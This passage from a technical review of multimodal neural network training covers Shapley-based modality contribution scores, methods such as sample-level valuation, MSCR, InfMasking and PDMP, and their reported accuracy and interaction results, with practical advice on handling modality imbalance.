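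For a single example, the network's answer is either right or wrong. Wei, Feng and colleagues set V(S) to the number of modalities in S if the network answers correctly with S, and to 0 otherwise. They replace missing modalities with zeros. With two modalities, the possible scores are as follows, apart from two rows that swap the modalities:

| Right with first only | Right with second only | Right with both | First modality's score | Second modality's score |
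|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

A modality with a score below 1 counts as low-contributing. If the network gets the example right, a score this low means that the other modality was enough on its own and this one was not. The scores are on a different scale from SHAPE's. A modality that the network ignores typically scores 0.5 on a correctly answered example, because adding it raises V from 1 to 2 without changing the answer.

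On two standard datasets, Kinetics Sounds and UCF-101, one modality had a much higher average score than the other. But which modality was weaker varied between examples, even within a class. In one motorcycling video, the motorcycle was hard to see and the network relied on the sound, while in another, a wheel was clearly visible and the network relied on the picture.

The sample-level training method gives the weaker modality extra practice:

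1. Train the network normally for several epochs (passes through the training data).
2. At the start of each later epoch, compute both scores for every training example.
3. For each modality with a score below 1, add extra copies of the example with the other modality set to zeros. The lower the score, the more copies.
4. Train on the enlarged dataset, then repeat from step 2.

A less computationally intensive, modality-level version scores a random 20% of the examples and finds the modality with the lower average score. It then adds copies of that modality's inputs throughout the training set, with a probability that rises with the gap between the averages.

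To test the methods without a dominant modality, the researchers built MM-Debiased, an audio-visual dataset with 10 classes, 11,368 training examples and 1,472 test examples. Audio and video have similar average scores on it, though either can be weaker on a given example. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks that join the two encoders' outputs. G-Blending is an earlier method that weights a separate loss for each modality.

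| Training method | Kinetics Sounds | UCF-101 | MM-Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 62.30 | 81.15 | 83.22 |
| G-Blending | 66.24 | 83.09 | 84.17 |
| Random extra copies | 64.69 | 82.56 | – |
| Extra copies of the stronger modality | 59.03 | 80.85 | – |
| Modality-level method | 66.65 | 83.46 | 84.31 |
| Sample-level method | 66.92 | 83.52 | 84.71 |

Giving extra practice to the stronger modality lowered accuracy, so the choice of modality matters. But adding random copies as often as the sample-level method adds its copies produced more than half of that method's gain on both datasets tested. Scoring every example also added little to the modality-level method. On MM-Debiased, where it should help most, the difference was 0.40 points, or about six test examples.

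Some of the gain may come from extra training on hard examples instead of better balance between the modalities. When the network is wrong with every combination of inputs, both modalities score 0, so the method adds more copies of each than of a modality that scores 0.5 on a correctly answered example. Adding intact copies of the hard examples would test this explanation.

The method also produces more balanced contribution scores than ordinary training does. But it trains the network on the same zero-filled inputs that the scores use, so part of the change could come from the network having adapted to zeros. That can't explain the higher test accuracy, because the test inputs were complete.

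The gains were smaller with fusion designs that let the encoders exchange information, at about one point or less. (The table for those designs also repeats the sample-level results for simple fusion, with different figures for UCF-101 and MM-Debiased.)

Xu and colleagues later compared 17 training methods on seven datasets. Sample-level valuation beat ordinary joint training on all seven, by 10.4 points on CREMA-D but by only 0.2 on VGGSound and on BalancedAV, the most balanced dataset. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Di Hu is an author of both papers.

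Later methods apply Shapley values to other parts of training. *PaSE* (2025) uses them to adjust the gradients in sentiment analysis, and *Modality-Aware SAM* (2025) uses them to weight each modality's loss. Nizam and colleagues use scores from a validation set to decide how often to hide each modality during training. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) multiplies the Shapley value by the modality's recent rate of improvement, because a modality can contribute a lot but have nothing left to gain from training.

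### Training for more interaction

Balanced contributions don't show that a network combines its inputs. The XOR and duplicated-input networks described earlier are both perfectly balanced, but only the XOR network needs both inputs. Three papers from October and November 2026, all with Liangjian Wen as an author, therefore propose training methods meant to increase interaction. They check the result with InterSHAP, which measures the share of a model's output behaviour due to interaction.

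*MSCR* builds on MCR, an earlier method that makes the modalities' encoders compete for influence on the prediction. It adds two penalties to the training of the fusion layers. The first applies when shuffling a modality's features within a batch changes the prediction a lot, with the most weight on the modality with the larger effect. The second applies unless the network's loss is at least a fixed margin below the loss from averaging two single-modality predictions. Both penalties act mainly on examples where even the better single-modality prediction gives the correct class a probability below about 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the setting.

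The first penalty could discourage cooperation, because a network that computes XOR perfectly is also very sensitive to shuffling. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling can disrupt useful interactions and that lower sensitivity doesn't guarantee cooperation, so they add the second penalty.

Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, hide random parts of each modality's features before fusion. When labels are available, the network must still predict the correct class c from what remains. Without labels, its combined representation must stay close to the one from complete features. The method aims to average the loss over infinitely many random masks, which is impossible to compute directly. It instead treats the masked representations as normally distributed, estimates their mean μ and covariance Σ from a few masks (four to eight in the trained models), and minimises an upper bound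 on the average loss:

−w(c)·μ + log Σⱼ exp( w(j)·μ + ½ w(j)ᵀ Σ w(j) )

Here w(j) is the classifier's weight vector for class j, and the sum runs over all classes. The covariance term penalises features whose masked versions give very different class scores.

The information-interactions bottleneck of Wen, Zheng and colleagues learns from unlabelled data. It adds a separate set of layers for information that depends on both modalities. The output of these layers for one altered copy of an example must match the combined representation of another altered copy and differ from the single-modality representations.

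The table compares each method with the same training minus its main addition. For MSCR, the comparison is MCR.

| Method | Dataset | InterSHAP before (%) | InterSHAP after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCR | CREMA-D | 5.22 | 10.31 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| MSCR | AVE | 4.74 | 9.16 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| MSCR | UCF101 | 12.10 | 18.21 | 52.9 | 54.4 |
| InfMasking | UR-FUNNY | 5.30 | 9.25 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
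| InfMasking | MIMIC | 1.19 | 1.67 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| InfMasking | MUTE (hateful content) | 0.25 | 8.91 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| InfMasking | MAMI (hateful content) | 3.81 | 6.73 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| Information-interactions bottleneck | UR-FUNNY | 5.78 | 7.32 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| Information-interactions bottleneck | MIMIC | 1.34 | 2.54 | – | – |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons that report it, but larger increases in InterSHAP did not reliably come with larger accuracy gains. With InfMasking, InterSHAP rose by 0.48 points and accuracy by 1.7 on MIMIC, while on UR-FUNNY they rose by 3.95 and 1.0. Compared with the bottleneck, the other November method, InfMasking has a higher InterSHAP on UR-FUNNY but lower accuracy (64.3% against 65.4%). On MIMIC, the bottleneck has the higher InterSHAP, and both methods reach 68.1% accuracy.

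Like the InterSHAP scores, the other evidence for MSCR needs careful reading. Among examples that both single-modality predictions got wrong, the share that the full network got right rose from 10% to 18% on CREMA-D, and from 5% to 34% on MOSI with video and text. MSCR is designed to produce this increase, since its penalties focus on examples where the single-modality predictions do badly. Overall accuracy on MOSI rose by only 1.5 points, so the network must also have lost correct answers elsewhere, unless both single-modality predictions fail on only about 5% of examples.

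### Is balance worth aiming for?

Some tasks need only one modality. On CMU-MOSEI, Xu and colleagues got 80.58% accuracy with text alone, 78.99% with ordinary joint training on text, audio and video, and 79.84% with sample-level valuation. The best of the 17 methods reached 81.18%, 0.6 points above text alone. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) points out that a modality's low contribution doesn't necessarily mean it was poorly trained, because different tasks rely on different modalities.

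Relying equally on two modalities can even be worse than using only one. Suppose two modalities give independent, unbiased estimates of a quantity, with error variances of 1 and 4. An equal average has a variance of 1.25, so it is less accurate than the better estimate alone. Weighting the estimates in inverse proportion to their variances, at 0.8 and 0.2, reduces the variance to 0.8. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) uses the same inverse-variance rule to decide how strongly training should depend on each modality.

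Xu and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying the settings of two balancing methods on CREMA-D. They measured imbalance as the gap between the two modalities' Shapley values. Reducing a large gap raised accuracy at first, but minimizing it lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of ordinary training. They recommend "relative balance", which lets the more informative modality contribute more.

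Wei, Luo and colleagues argue that the modality with the best unimodal accuracy should dominate training. Their method, PDMP, multiplies that modality's gradients by a constant, usually 15. If the other modality would otherwise dominate, PDMP divides its gradients by the same constant; if not, it multiplies them by that constant too. Accuracy rose from 58.83% to 80.21% on CREMA-D and from 66.15% to 71.28% on AVE.

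The AVE result doesn't support their argument, because audio already dominated and PDMP multiplied both modalities' gradients by 15. Raising the learning rate by the same factor gave 69.16%. On CREMA-D, the higher learning rate gave only 63.45%, so changing the balance clearly helped. But the better modality on CREMA-D varies between studies, even with the same family of encoder. Wei, Luo and colleagues found that video was better, by 62% to 57%, while Xu and colleagues and *MSCR* both found that audio was. A developer who uses this rule should rank the modalities on their own data and encoders.

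Three earlier balancing methods lowered accuracy on AVE, but four others raised it, to between 67.40% and 70.92%. Wei, Luo and colleagues argue that the best of these four improve each encoder separately but are still limited because they aim for balance. PDMP was only 0.36 percentage points more accurate than the top-scoring balancing method.

Wei, Feng and colleagues accept that some modalities are naturally more informative than others. For example, a video of someone drawing shows the activity much better than its soundtrack does. They say their method restores contributions that training has suppressed but cannot make all modalities contribute equally. They leave accounting for the natural difference to future work.

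### When a score improves but the predictions don't

As the SNLI results showed, a network's cooperation score can rise because the network gets worse when an input is missing. The same loss can also make its contributions look more balanced. In this invented example, guessing gives 50% accuracy:

| | First only (%) | Second only (%) | Both (%) | First contribution | Second contribution | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
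| Before | 80 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| After | 60 | 60 | 90 | 20 | 20 | +20 |

The network has lost 20 points of accuracy on the first modality alone and gained none on complete inputs, yet the two contributions are now equal and cooperation has risen. The contributions differ by V(1) − V(2), so lowering the higher single-modality accuracy closes the gap just as raising the lower one does.

InfMasking shows that a related loss can happen in practice. On MAMI, where InterSHAP and accuracy both rose, accuracy with the text completely removed fell from 64.90% to 61.53%. On MOSI it fell from 53.21% to 47.33%. In the other six combinations of dataset and removed modality, the network did better with InfMasking than without it.

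Good predictions may not need interaction between modalities. In *MSCR*'s comparison, ordinary joint training reached 74.6% on CREMA-D and 82.2% on AVE with the stronger encoders. Combining the predictions of separately trained unimodal models, with no further training, gave 84.6% and 88.4%. MSCR reached 86.4% and 89.3%, so combining separate models achieved about 85% of its improvement over joint training. If the combination is an average of class probabilities, its InterSHAP is zero by construction.

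Combining separate models doesn't always beat joint training. On MOSI, combining video and text models gave 70.5%, below the 73.0% from joint training, and adding an audio model lowered the result to 67.2%. Combining separate models is still a useful baseline for any claim that a network needs more interaction.

### What to do about each pattern

When one modality contributes almost nothing, the developer should first train a model on that modality alone. If that model beats guessing, the developer can combine its predictions with those of a model trained on the other modality, using validation data to choose the weights. If the combination outperforms the joint network, joint training has left useful information unused, and the developer can try training the weak modality more or starting from separately trained encoders. A modality that is useless alone may still matter in combination,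 so the developer should also train a network whose layers can compare inputs from both modalities directly. If none of these changes raises validation accuracy, the low contribution is probably right for the task, and increasing it could make the predictions worse.

Negative cooperation usually needs no correction, since it often means that either input can partly replace the other. If both inputs are always available and one is expensive, the developer can retrain without it and compare the accuracies. The fusion does need correcting when a network does worse with both inputs than with the better one alone, as when adding clinical data lowered Lluna's accuracy below its result from PET scans alone. One option is to give the less reliable input less weight.

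If a network has a high cooperation score but poor accuracy when an input is missing, the developer should compare it with models trained on only the remaining inputs. If those models do much better, the developer can retrain the network with modality dropout or keep the separate models as a fallback, and should then recompute the cooperation score. The InfMasking results without text show that masking parts of a modality during training is not a substitute for removing all of it. If the separate models also do badly, the task probably needs both inputs, and the system should ask for the missing one or decline to answer.
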